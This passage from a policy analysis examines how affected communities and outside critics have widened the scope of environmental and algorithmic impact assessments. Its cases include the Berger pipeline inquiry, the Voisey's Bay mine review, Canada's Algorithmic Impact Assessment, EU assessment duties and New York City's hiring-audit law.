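The 2006 ruling did affect another agency. In the Ninth Circuit's *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), a group contested the redevelopment of a Navy site in central San Diego. The judges said the Navy had to address a possible terrorist attack and found that it had done so adequately.

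### Different results from a wider scope

The asbestos groups and Mothers for Peace each forced an agency to analyse a hazard that it had deliberately excluded. The EPA then found a new unreasonable risk, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reaffirmed its earlier decision.

The hazards themselves explain some of the difference. Researchers have measured asbestos fibres in the air around building work and followed exposed workers for decades, but there is no comparable record of attacks on fuel casks. The casks are heavy structures of steel and concrete, and the Commission's staff may well have been right that an attack would release little radiation. Outsiders had no good way to check this because the most important evidence stayed secret, whereas the public could comment on the EPA's draft evaluation and independent scientists reviewed it.

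The agencies also differed in their willingness to reconsider what they had excluded. The administration that completed the second asbestos evaluation had not written the 2017 exclusion and generally favoured wider evaluations. At Diablo Canyon, the Commission had argued for years that the missing analysis would be useless. Its staff then produced the analysis, and the Commission itself ruled on the objections to it.

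The laws also differ in what they require agencies to do after the analysis. Under TSCA, a finding of unreasonable risk requires the EPA to regulate, so the asbestos groups could go back to court when the agency missed its deadline. NEPA would not have required the Commission to refuse the licence even if its staff had found a serious danger.

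## Public inquiries and reviews that let communities set the questions

A court can make an assessor study an omitted harm only if the law already required it. A government can go further and let someone other than the developer decide what to study, after hearing from the people who may be harmed. Canada did this for a gas pipeline in the 1970s and a nickel mine in the 1990s. Both reviews considered Indigenous land claims, which assessments usually left out.

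### The Mackenzie Valley pipeline

In March 1974, Canadian Arctic Gas, a group of energy companies, applied to build a pipeline from the gas fields of northern Alaska across the northern Yukon to the Mackenzie Delta, then south along the Mackenzie Valley. The pipeline would cost about $7 billion (all sums here are in Canadian dollars). About half the region's people were Dene, Inuit or Métis, and they had not settled their land claims with the federal government.

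That month, the cabinet appointed Thomas Berger, a judge from British Columbia, to hold an inquiry. Under the order, which *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland* (Berger, 1977) reprints, he was to recommend the "terms and conditions that should be imposed" on any right-of-way across federal land, considering the pipeline's social, environmental and economic impact on the region. Read narrowly, the order assumed that somebody would build the pipeline and limited him to recommending how. But his terms of reference also included government guidelines from 1972, which treated the gas pipeline as the start of a corridor that might later hold an oil pipeline, a railway and power lines.

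Berger held preliminary hearings in four towns on how to run the inquiry and what it should cover. *Preliminary Materials* (Knowles and Waddell, 1975) reproduces the ruling on scope that he issued on 12 July 1974.

The main dispute was about land claims. Indigenous organisations wanted to argue that the government should grant no right-of-way until it had settled their claims. Arctic Gas replied that Berger could consider only conditions that the company would carry out. Berger disagreed, because the order required him to study the pipeline's impact on northern society, and a condition that the government had to meet could change that impact. He ruled only that the organisations could make their case, without deciding whether they were right. He added that Arctic Gas meant to argue that the pipeline would not prejudice the claims, and the other side needed a chance to answer.

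| Matter in dispute | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Land claims | Included | They bear on the pipeline's social impact |
| A later oil pipeline in the same corridor | Included | The 1972 guidelines required it |
| Gas fields and the smaller pipes that collect the gas | Included | They are plainly part of the same system |
| Dams on the Great Bear River to power the pipeline | Included if the proposal became serious | They would serve the pipeline |
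| Other ways of carrying the gas | Only as a help in setting conditions | The inquiry concerned a pipeline right-of-way |
| Gas producers' revenues | Excluded | Parliament sets royalties and taxes |
| The national economy | Excluded, except for effects on the North | The order said "regionally" |

The government's guidelines had already included the corridor in the scope, so affected people deserve little credit for that. Land claims are much better evidence of their influence, because affected people asked for them to be considered and Berger agreed over the developer's objection.

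Berger's ruling on the gas fields went further than American courts now require. Because other companies would own the fields and build the collecting pipes, an agency could probably have left them out as separate projects under *Seven County*. Berger told the inquiry's lawyer to obtain the evidence, by subpoena if necessary, so the objectors did not have to gather it themselves.

### Paying the objectors

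The preliminary hearings also showed that many groups could not afford to take part. Berger sets out five conditions for a grant in the second volume of his report. A group had to represent a clear interest that the inquiry ought to hear, and show that separate representation would add something substantial. It also had to have a record of concern for that interest, lack enough money of its own, and have a definite plan for spending the grant and accounting for it.

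The government paid $1,773,918 to Indigenous organisations, environmental groups, northern municipalities and northern businesses, about 36% of the $4.94 million in public money that the inquiry had cost by the spring of 1977. The groups decided for themselves how to spend their funding. The environmental groups set up a joint organisation that hired staff and did its own research. The government also funded northern businessmen who favoured the pipeline, which made it harder to dismiss the programme as a subsidy for opponents.

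The oil and gas industry had reportedly spent about $50 million on pipeline studies, 28 times as much as the grants. But Berger required every main participant to list its relevant studies and give copies to any participant who asked. The objectors could therefore spend their money finding weaknesses in the industry's research instead of repeating it, which would have cost far more.

### Hearings in 35 communities

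Berger held two kinds of hearing. In Yellowknife, about 300 experts gave evidence and lawyers cross-examined them. The inquiry also travelled to all 35 communities in the region, where almost 1,000 people spoke, many through interpreters. It stayed in each place until everyone who wanted to speak had done so.

Indigenous organisations had asked him to finish the community hearings before the experts began. He held both over the same period instead, so that villagers could answer what the experts had said about them. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation broadcast daily summaries in English and the region's Indigenous languages. Both pipeline companies sent representatives to every community hearing. If they thought people had misunderstood the project, they could give a presentation instead of cross-examining villagers.

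The villagers contributed facts as well as opinions. Berger used accounts from both Inuit hunters and biologists to assess how easily development could damage the Beaufort Sea. Local people also taught him about oil spills and ice that scrapes the seabed.

Their evidence also changed the economic analysis. Berger found that food and other goods from hunting, fishing and trapping were far more important to the northern economy than officials had thought. Counting only wages would have shown the pipeline's jobs as a gain and left out the food that families might lose. Most of the jobs would also have been temporary, since construction in the North would need about 6,000 workers but the finished pipeline only about 250, most of them technicians from the south.

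### What Berger recommended

Berger advised the government never to allow a pipeline across the northern Yukon, where it would threaten a herd of at least 110,000 caribou. He recommended delaying a pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley for ten years.

Berger's reasons for the delay show how much the ruling on scope mattered. He thought that a pipeline along the valley was feasible "from an environmental point of view" if the government planned and regulated it strictly. He wanted to postpone it because he thought it would do great social damage and because construction would settle the region's future before its people could negotiate their land claims. If Arctic Gas had kept land claims out of the inquiry in 1974, he would have lost one of his two main reasons for delay.

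The government rejected the Arctic Gas route in 1977 and agreed with the United States on a route along the Alaska Highway instead. Berger's influence on that decision is less certain than his influence on the scope. The National Energy Board reached similar conclusions that July, and the rival route gave ministers another way to deliver Alaskan gas. Arctic Gas also had an unsolved engineering problem, because its chilled pipe could freeze the soil around it and make the ground heave.

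The claims took much longer than ten years to settle. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Berger Commission* reports that by 2000 three of the region's Indigenous peoples had reached agreements and communities in the valley strongly supported a pipeline. Three Indigenous organisations formed a group to represent First Nations' interests in a new project, which its backers cancelled in 2017. The change in local opinion supports Berger's view that many people objected to building a pipeline before the claims were settled rather than to any pipeline at all.

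Later reviews borrowed from his methods, but *The Immediate and Lasting Impact of the Inquiry* notes that governments gave them more limited mandates.

### The Voisey's Bay nickel mine

Berger listened to communities about which questions to ask, but he alone made the rulings. Twenty years later, the Innu and the Inuit of Labrador helped write the terms of reference for the review of a large proposed mine. The Voisey's Bay Nickel Company, owned by the mining company Inco, wanted to dig it on land that both peoples claimed.

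On 31 January 1997, the federal and provincial governments, the Innu Nation and the Labrador Inuit Association signed a memorandum, which the Voisey's Bay Mine and Mill Environmental Assessment Panel reprinted in its 1999 report. Each of the four parties nominated three people for a panel of up to five, and the federal government had to appoint at least one of each party's nominees. Panel members could not work for any of the parties.

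The Innu and the Inuit had each written a report on the issues in 1996. Under the memorandum, the panel had to review both reports before drafting its guidelines for the company's environmental impact statement. It then had to hold scoping meetings in seven Labrador communities and give spoken comments as much weight as written ones. The panel added meetings in three other places and issued the final guidelines 140 days after its appointment.

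An ordinary Canadian assessment at the time asked mainly whether a project was likely to cause significant harm after the developer had taken steps to reduce it. The Voisey's Bay guidelines also asked whether the mine would make a positive contribution to the region. According to the Voisey's Bay panel, they required the company to:

- explain how the mine would bring lasting and fairly shared benefits to Indigenous people, other Labrador residents and the province;
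- describe how it would protect the plants and animals that future generations would need;
- show that it had designed the project to avoid serious or irreversible damage, instead of leaving others to prove the danger;
- use Indigenous knowledge, or help Indigenous people present it to the panel themselves.

The panel defined Indigenous knowledge to include values and priorities as well as observations of wildlife. It also said in the guidelines that it would examine the consequences of starting the mine before a land claims agreement.

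The question about lasting benefits led the panel to consider how fast the company would dig. A mine that closed after a few years would leave workers without pensions and towns without new businesses. The panel concluded that the mine should last at least 25 years, with slower production if necessary. The company had proposed to process 20,000 tonnes of ore a day and expected to work the open pit for eight years. The project that went ahead in 2002 was for 6,000 tonnes a day, according to The Northern Miner's *Voisey's Bay clears final hurdle* (2002). At that rate, the pit's 32 million tonnes would last almost 15 years.

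The smaller mine cannot be attributed to the panel alone. *Sustainability assessment and conflict resolution* (Gibson, 2006) considers the assessment together with the negotiations that surrounded and followed it. A company worried about volatile nickel prices might also have chosen to start smaller anyway.

It is also hard to credit the panel with the limits on winter shipping, which breaks the sea ice that hunters cross. The panel advised against shipping through the ice attached to the shore until the Labrador Inuit Association and the government were satisfied about the effects, but the association had already called for a separate shipping agreement in its *Submission on the Proposed Voisey's Bay Mining Development, Environmental Management* (1998). Poitras reports in *How industry, Indigenous nations and provincial leaders forged a consensus in Labrador* (2021) that the mine's owners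 still stop shipping every 6 December to protect the ice.

But the company had told the panel that it wanted to ship all year except in early spring and while the ice was forming, so the December pause resembles the company's own plan. The panel's clearer contribution was to recommend that winter shipping wait until the Inuit were satisfied.

The Innu shared control over the review's questions but still lost some important arguments. One of their experts wanted the panel to presume that the mine would damage the environment unless strong evidence showed otherwise. The Innu Nation also objected to a plan that relied on monitoring the damage and correcting it later. It commissioned an economic report on the limits of what mining can contribute to sustainable development (Green 1998). The panel found no plausible case that the mine would cause serious, irreversible harm, and recommended approval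 with conditions.

One condition was that land claims agreements, or binding measures with the same effect, should be in place before work started. In June 2002, members of both groups voted on agreements with Inco that covered jobs and training. The Inuit approved theirs by 1,608 votes to 344 and the Innu by 383 to 180.

### The smelter that stayed out

A citizens' group failed to widen the same review. The company also planned a smelter and refinery at Argentia, on the island of Newfoundland, which the two governments had agreed to assess separately from the mine. The Citizens' Mining Council, an environmental group, wanted a single assessment covering both. A federal department refused, and the group went to court. East Coast Environmental Law's *Citizens' Mining Council of Newfoundland and Labrador Inc. v. Canada* explains that the Federal Court accepted the group's right to sue but dismissed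 its case in 1999 because the ministers had made no error of law.

The four parties to the memorandum had described the project as a mine and mill that would ship its product to a smelter elsewhere, and this limit was already in place when the panel asked the public to raise issues. The public could add questions about the mine, but a group that had not helped write the memorandum had little chance of adding a second industrial plant to the review.

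### Health on Alaska's North Slope

The North Slope Borough, a local government in northern Alaska, got health effects included in a federal assessment by helping to write it. The borough's permanent residents are mostly Iñupiat, an Indigenous people who depend heavily on caribou, fish and whales. They had long worried about the health effects of oil development, which US environmental impact statements rarely analysed.

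The Borough was a cooperating agency in the Bureau of Land Management's study of oil leasing in the National Petroleum Reserve, so it could contribute text and analysis, although the Bureau kept the final decision. For this study, Aaron Wernham, a physician, led the first health impact assessment formally included in a US environmental impact statement. He published an account of it in *EcoHealth* in 2007.

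Wernham's team combined residents' concerns with published research to trace how drilling might affect health. If pipelines and roads drive caribou away, for example, hunters bring home less meat, families buy more processed food, and diabetes may become more common. The team also identified possible increases in asthma, injuries, alcohol and drug abuse, domestic violence and suicide. It considered benefits too, including jobs and oil revenue that pays for clinics. The analysis was qualitative, so it did not estimate how much any illness might increase.

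This clearly widened the assessment, but its effect on the leasing decision is harder to judge. In 2008, the Bureau put off leasing about 430,000 acres near Teshekpuk Lake for ten years, but conservationists had long fought over that area because of its geese and caribou. The health study's influence is clearer in the smaller measures that addressed its findings, such as monitoring wild food for contaminants.

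### An assessment run by the Squamish Nation

Some Indigenous governments now carry out their own assessments and set their own scope. The Squamish Nation in British Columbia did this for Woodfibre LNG, a plant to liquefy natural gas on the coast north of Vancouver. In 2015, the Nation approved the project subject to 25 conditions, which the company accepted in a binding agreement.

The company had planned to cool the plant with seawater and return the warmed water to the inlet, where Squamish members feared it would harm the herring. The province approved this design. The Squamish Nation then chose air cooling, and the company had to ask the province to amend its approval. Because the province had already accepted the original design, the change is unusually good evidence that an Indigenous-led assessment altered a project.

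Such clear evidence is uncommon. In 2017, the Stk'emlúpsemc te Secwépemc Nation rejected the Ajax copper and gold mine near Kamloops after doing its own assessment, and the province refused the mine later that year. But the governments' assessment had also found significant harm, so the province might have refused it anyway.

### Money, time, independence and bargaining power

The successful cases share several features, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. Most of the detailed accounts also come from people who ran the process, including Berger, the Voisey's Bay panel and Wernham. They had good access to the facts but had a reason to think well of their own work.

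Funding probably improved the quality of the evidence more than it affected the scope. The Indigenous organisations won Berger's ruling on land claims after the same preliminary hearings at which the need for grants became clear, so the grants can't explain the ruling, but they help explain how the organisations could question expert witnesses for 20 months. At Voisey's Bay, the panel reports that 12 groups shared $150,000 for the first phase, which included scoping, and 13 groups shared $259,000 for the second. Canada's present law also provides funding for participants at this early stage.

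Who controls the work may matter more than who pays for it. The Voisey's Bay company paid for Innu and Inuit studies, and the panel understood that the company had not tried to influence them. Before Berger's inquiry, pipeline companies gave $3.5 million to an independent board of scientists and engineers, who then criticised the Arctic Gas proposal in many respects.

Time seems to have helped people prepare, but the decisions on scope were quick. Berger ruled less than four months after his appointment, and the Voisey's Bay panel took less than five. But the Innu and the Inuit had written their reports on the issues months before the panel existed. A short scoping period may therefore be enough for a community that already knows what it wants to ask, but far too short for one that has only just heard of the project.

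Berger's rulings are good evidence that an independent assessor can widen a scope over a developer's objection. He also refused requests from an environmental group, which suggests that he was not simply siding with the objectors. But independence was not necessary in Alaska, where the Borough had a direct interest in the result and a federal agency kept control.

Bargaining power is the explanation that best fits all the cases. In 1973, the year before Berger's appointment, he had argued a case for the Nisga'a people in which the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that Aboriginal title could exist in Canadian law. Some Dene leaders also warned him that they might resist the pipeline by force, though he wrote that his recommendation did not depend on this. In Labrador, the company began building a road in the spring of 1997 and stopped in June when Indigenous groups went to court, according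 to Canadian Mining Journal's *Made in Canada*. The North Slope Borough had formal powers as a local government, and the Squamish Nation had rights that made its consent valuable to the company.

The Citizens' Mining Council lost its case, and it had no land claim or governing powers. A handful of cases is too few to prove that this was why it lost, and its request for a single study of two distant plants was also more ambitious than most. But the fishing villages in the terminal example would be in much the same position unless they had land rights or a local government willing to act for them.

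## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and similar duties

In April 2019, Canada brought in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, partly to protect people who apply for visas or unemployment benefits. These applicants have none of the bargaining power that the Innu and the Inuit had in Labrador. They deal with the government one at a time and may not know that software helped to sort their files. Under the directive, federal departments must assess how a system could affect people before they use it to make or support decisions about them, and must publish the result.

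Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, maintains both the questionnaire and the directive that requires it. A benefit claimant could complain about scope either because the department assessed the system but missed a harm, or because it decided that the system needed no assessment.

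### How the questionnaire produces a score

Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the assistant deputy minister whose programme will use the system is normally responsible for completing the questionnaire. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions that add points for risk and 41 that add points for mitigation (steps to reduce the risk).

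| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The impact questions cover rights, equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. A department can't shorten this list to suit a project. But the questions about data can add slightly more points than those about impact, so the score partly reflects how the system handles information rather than what it does to people.

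The department's risk points, as a percentage of 169, determine which of four impact levels applies. Each level brings further duties. The duties in this table come from the 2023 text.

| Level | Share of risk points | Some of the department's duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Publish a general explanation of common results |
| II | 26–50% | Have at least one expert review the system; explain refusals to the people concerned |
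| III | 51–75% | Leave the final decision to a human; get approval from the department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | Have at least two experts review the system; get approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

No score forbids a system. Even at Level IV, ministers can approve it.

A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a benefits office gives software that decides claims 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum. This puts the software at Level III, so a human must make the final decision. The deduction lowers the score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which moves the software to Level II and means it may decide claims without direct human involvement.

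A department needs 62 of the 77 mitigation points to earn the deduction. It can get up to 67 without consulting anyone, so it could skip consultation and still qualify if it did nearly everything else. Consultation could give a department that is a few points short enough to qualify. The scoring therefore gives some departments a weak reason to consult.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells staff who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is strict on mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but lenient on risk questions. If nobody in the benefits office knows how long a wrongly refused claimant would suffer, staff choose the option for the briefest effects, and the system looks safer. Claimants could often supply the answer, but asking them may raise the office's risk score.

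### Review and publication

Departments complete the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers fit the system they built. They publish the later version as the final result. The earlier version would be more useful to anyone who wanted to widen the assessment, since designers can still change the system easily at that point, but the secretariat's instructions don't call for publishing it.

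From Level II upwards, the department must also consult experts and publish their review, or a plain-language summary of it, before launch. It chooses the experts from government, universities, non-governmental organisations or contractors. It can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. A good reviewer may well notice that the assessment has left out a group of people, but the 2023 text doesn't require the reviewer to speak to anyone in that group.

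### An answer about Employment Insurance

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model used in Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit, is 20 pages long. The department expected the model to improve the service by letting officers give more attention to critical tasks.

For one question, the department had to describe how it would keep the model confined to the client needs it had identified. It answered that "strict adherence" to the secretariat's guidelines was crucial and that the directive required a rigorous approval process. This answer is nearly circular, because the questionnaire is itself one of the directive's requirements.

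The department then said that agents manually check a random selection of claims for which no change in benefit is expected. Random checks can reveal claims that the model wrongly set aside, which officers might otherwise never open. This detail is more useful to a claimants' group than a promise to follow the guidelines, because the group could ask how many claims the agents check, how often they find a mistake, and whether the mistakes fall more heavily on, for example, seasonal workers.

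### Where affected people's views enter

Several questions give affected people a place in the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the wording, under which a department must state:

- whether clients, the media, auditors or parliamentary committees have raised problems with the existing service, who raised them and what the department did about them;
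- which clients will suffer the most significant negative effects;
- whether it consulted the clients whom the system will affect most, and those whom it will harm;
- why not, if it didn't;
- whether anyone it consulted raised significant concerns, and how it dealt with them.

The form has boxes for concerns about fairness, transparency, barriers to access, surveillance, privacy, human rights, accessibility and accuracy, plus one for anything else. The questionnaire therefore records affected people's views in the department's words. Claimants don't submit their own statement, and no question covers what they thought the assessment should have examined. A department can also answer that it consulted nobody, as long as it explains why.

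That explanation may still help objectors, because the department has to publish, under the name of the responsible official, that it did not consult the people affected, and a journalist or a member of Parliament can quote it. In an environmental assessment, villagers often have to work out for themselves that nobody consulted them.

The 2023 directive also gives people recourse, but only against decisions. Someone who loses a benefit can challenge that decision but can't use the procedure to argue that the department rated the system too low, at Level II instead of Level III, or overlooked people without a fixed address.

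San José, in California, tried to involve residents earlier. The city ran a pilot in which companies used street images to train software to recognise potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people lived in. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by the US research institute Data & Society, describes the institute's work with the city's digital privacy office on an assessment process that would let community organisations respond to the pilot and "inform its scope". They could ask, for example, whether the software should look for tents at all. The public backlash came when a journalist reported on the pilot, and the account is better evidence that a city can plan such a process than that residents can use it to change a project. Other designs rely on workshops with patients or the public.

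### How the directive came to cover hiring

The directive originally applied only to services for people outside the government, so a department needed an assessment for software that helped decide visa applications but not for software that helped choose its own staff.

In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies explained why the secretariat's AI policy team wanted to change the directive's scope. Ministers' offices, academics and journalists had objected to it. The media had also reported that the government was recruiting executives with automated systems, which shortlisted candidates based on behavioural assessments and matched them with vacancies. Bitar and colleagues cited New York City's new law on hiring software as an example of what other governments were doing.

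The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted on the proposal in autumn 2022. Its *3rd Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022) reports 17 written submissions, 58% of them from within the federal government. Based on the review's percentages, about ten came from federal bodies, three from agents of Parliament (independent watchdogs such as the Auditor General), two from academics and two from public service unions. The secretariat also held roundtables with groups that included the Canadian Human Rights Commission and networks of federal employees who face discrimination.

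Most participants supported the extension to internal services or did not object. The amended directive took effect on 25 April 2023. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), the government's chief information officer gave hiring, performance management and security screening as examples of what the directive now covered. Departments had six months to make new systems comply and a year for existing ones.

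Assessments of internal systems followed. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists one for a staffing pilot called Knockri, released in February 2024, and in April the government released another for an AI assistant meant to reduce a backlog of federal pay cases. This is good evidence that outside criticism changed the scope, because the old text excluded such systems, the policy team cited the criticism as a reason to remove the exclusion, and departments then assessed systems like these. It is much harder to know whether any applicant was treated differently as a result.

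The federal employees who gained from the change were unusually well placed to ask for it, because they have unions and the secretariat invited those unions to comment. The categories of written submissions include no group representing benefit claimants or visa applicants, though such people make up much of the public that the directive was written to protect.

Participants also widened what each assessment covers. The secretariat had proposed a new category of impact on the equality, dignity and autonomy of federal public servants. Some participants argued that privacy was central to assessing impact. The secretariat added privacy and extended the category to all individuals, and the 2025 questionnaire includes a question in those terms.

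Other requests got less:

| Request | The secretariat's response |
|---|---|
| Open, inclusive participation in designing systems and reviewing policy | More groups on the list of possible consultees; a promise to encourage outside consultation |
| Consulting unions before automating services that affect staff | Unions added to the same list |
| Outside oversight of how departments handle the risks they find | Internal compliance checks and new guidance |
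| A right for clients to ask for a non-automated service | Left for a future review |
| Compulsory publication of data on compliance | Left for a future review |
| New weights for the questions | Left for a future review |

The secretariat was more willing to add a topic or an option to the form than to give anyone outside government a right they could use against a department. Adding a union to a list of possible consultees doesn't require any department to consult it.

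### The fourth review and what remains outside

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat began a fourth review of the directive in 2024 and took comments until 8 January 2025 (*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*). Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed applying the directive to agents of Parliament, requiring a report on each system's compliance, and defining unacceptable uses of AI, such as inferring people's emotions to judge their skills without human oversight. A list of unacceptable uses would rule out some systems entirely, which the scoring system does not do.

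At least some of these proposals appear to have been adopted. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's (2024) guide to the directive's scope listed agents of Parliament as excluded, but the June 2025 edition, *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, does not. The current instructions for the questionnaire also mention a second reporting requirement that was not in the 2023 text.

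In autumn 2024, the secretariat proposed asking departments whether a system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeded its potential impacts. The spring 2025 text doesn't include that question. Departments still describe benefits and harms separately, but they don't have to state whether one outweighs the other.

AIGS Canada, an outside group that works on AI governance and safety, asked for more demanding requirements. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls for mandatory safety cases, continuous monitoring and safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. The 2025 questionnaire includes questions about monitoring but none that requires a safety case.

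The June 2025 guide still leaves a good deal outside the directive:

- The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its own statute, although its decisions affect almost every adult in the country.
- The Canadian Armed Forces are outside the directive, but the Department of National Defence is covered.
- National security systems are exempt, though the secretariat urges departments to comply as far as they safely can.
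- Systems from before April 2020 are exempt unless a department has significantly modified them.
- Software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age, doesn't count because it replaces no human judgement.
- Systems used solely for research, or running in a test environment, are exempt.

The directive has exempted tests for years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed wording that also named research and experimentation. The secretariat argues that the requirements would burden researchers and discourage departments from exploring the technology. This argument is reasonable, because a system that runs on sample data in a laboratory does not decide anyone's claim.

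Under the guide, a system is covered once it affects real people. A small pilot is covered if its results contribute to decisions about even a few clients, and a department can't avoid an assessment by calling a live system a test. But designers make many important choices while a system is still in the laboratory, such as which past decisions it learns from. Departments that intend to deploy a system are supposed to plan for compliance during that period, though outsiders have little chance to check whether they do.

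Deciding whether the directive covers a system can also take judgement. It covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer, but not one that sends people to government websites. The main test is whether the system contributes to an administrative decision, one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments apply this test themselves, with help from their own lawyers, and the 2023 text provides no way for a claimant to contest the result.

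### The published record

Bitar and colleagues counted only five published assessments in the directive's first years. They attributed the low number partly to the pandemic and the exemption for older systems, and thought some institutions might not have known about the directive. They also noted that the secretariat had not disciplined anyone for breaking it. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, reported that by August 2024 the bodies that had assessed their systems included the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

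In November 2025, the government published a much longer list, its first federal AI register, which covers 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, to make the government more efficient.

The difference between five assessments and 409 systems doesn't show that departments ignored the directive, because the counts are years apart and the register includes early projects and tools that play no part in decisions about individuals. Checking compliance would require comparing the number of assessments with the number of systems that needed one, but outsiders can't easily work out how many did.

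The reason, according to Das and colleagues, is that departments put plenty in the register about what each system can do and who built it, but little about the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that its use demands of staff. Whether a system falls under the directive depends on how it contributes to an officer's decision, and the register lacks that kind of detail. Das and colleagues call the result "visibility without contestability". Their reading of the gaps is partly interpretive, because one of them did the initial coding and the team settled disagreements by discussion, without measuring how consistently different people would have coded the entries.

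Clear cases of outsiders getting a published assessment changed are hard to find. The portal shows when each record was last modified, but not what changed or why. The record for the Knockri pilot changed on 21 November 2024, and one for software that helps process privately sponsored refugee applications changed the next day. Different departments published the two records, so the timing looks more like routine maintenance than a response to critics. Readers could easily check whether critics had prompted a change if departments had to publish a short list of changes with each new version, including who had asked for them.

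### Similar duties in the European Union

European and New York rules also leave the first decision about coverage to the organisation that uses the system.

| Duty | Who first decides whether it applies | Must the assessor seek affected people's views? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The department | No, but it must report whether it did | The completed questionnaire |
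| EU data protection impact assessment | The organisation using the data | "Where appropriate" | Usually nothing |
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | The organisation using the AI system | No | A summary, for many public bodies |
| New York City hiring audit | The employer | No | A summary of the results |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. Article 35(9) requires the organisation to seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate", without compromising commercial or public interests or security. This goes further than Canada's directive because it makes consultation a duty, but the organisation judges when the duty applies.

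In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities tried to limit organisations' freedom not to consult the people affected. An organisation that decides not to consult them should record its reasons, such as the need to keep a business plan confidential. If it consults them and then goes against their views, it should record why. These records would help objectors, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish them, and published assessments are rare. A regulator can demand to see the records, but a worker who suspects that the employer consulted nobody usually has to complain to the regulator, which may not check.

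The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk systems. This duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms those groups face, and explain what they will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

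In its 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament wanted organisations other than small firms to involve representatives of affected groups in this assessment as far as possible, and to give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond. In the final Act, only the introductory recitals mention that organisations could involve such representatives where appropriate. The Act also requires the EU's AI Office to write a template questionnaire and, as in Canada, whoever drafts the questions will determine much of the scope of every later assessment.

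The Act originally set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this class of high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest.

### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use the software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

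The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law requires these figures for sex, race and ethnicity but not for age or disability, so software could reject nearly every deaf applicant and the published results wouldn't show it.

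Whether an employer needs an audit depends on how much weight it gives the software, which outsiders rarely know. Under the city's rules, the law applies if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives the score 30% of the weight and the interview and references 35% each can treat the software as outside the law, even though the score will decide between candidates who did equally well on everything else.

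For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the documents required by New York City's Local Law 144 from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that its software isn't covered, or may be ignoring the rules.

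The city relied largely on complaints to find offenders. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring software in the law's first two years. This is not surprising, since a rejected applicant who received no notice would have had little reason to suspect that software was involved. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

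## Exercises in which the public names or ranks AI risks

An organisation can also find out what an assessment has missed by asking the public before anyone complains. Since 2023, companies, universities and non-profits have described AI systems to groups of people and asked what could go wrong. Most of these exercises are voluntary, unlike the legal duties to consult in Canada and the EU, so the organiser decides whom to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answers.

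### A vote on what OpenAI should test

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, polled 1,000 Americans on AI safety. The participants matched the national census in age, gender, income and region. According to the non-profit's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant that it would meet some of the participants and respond to the results, but it did not promise to follow them.

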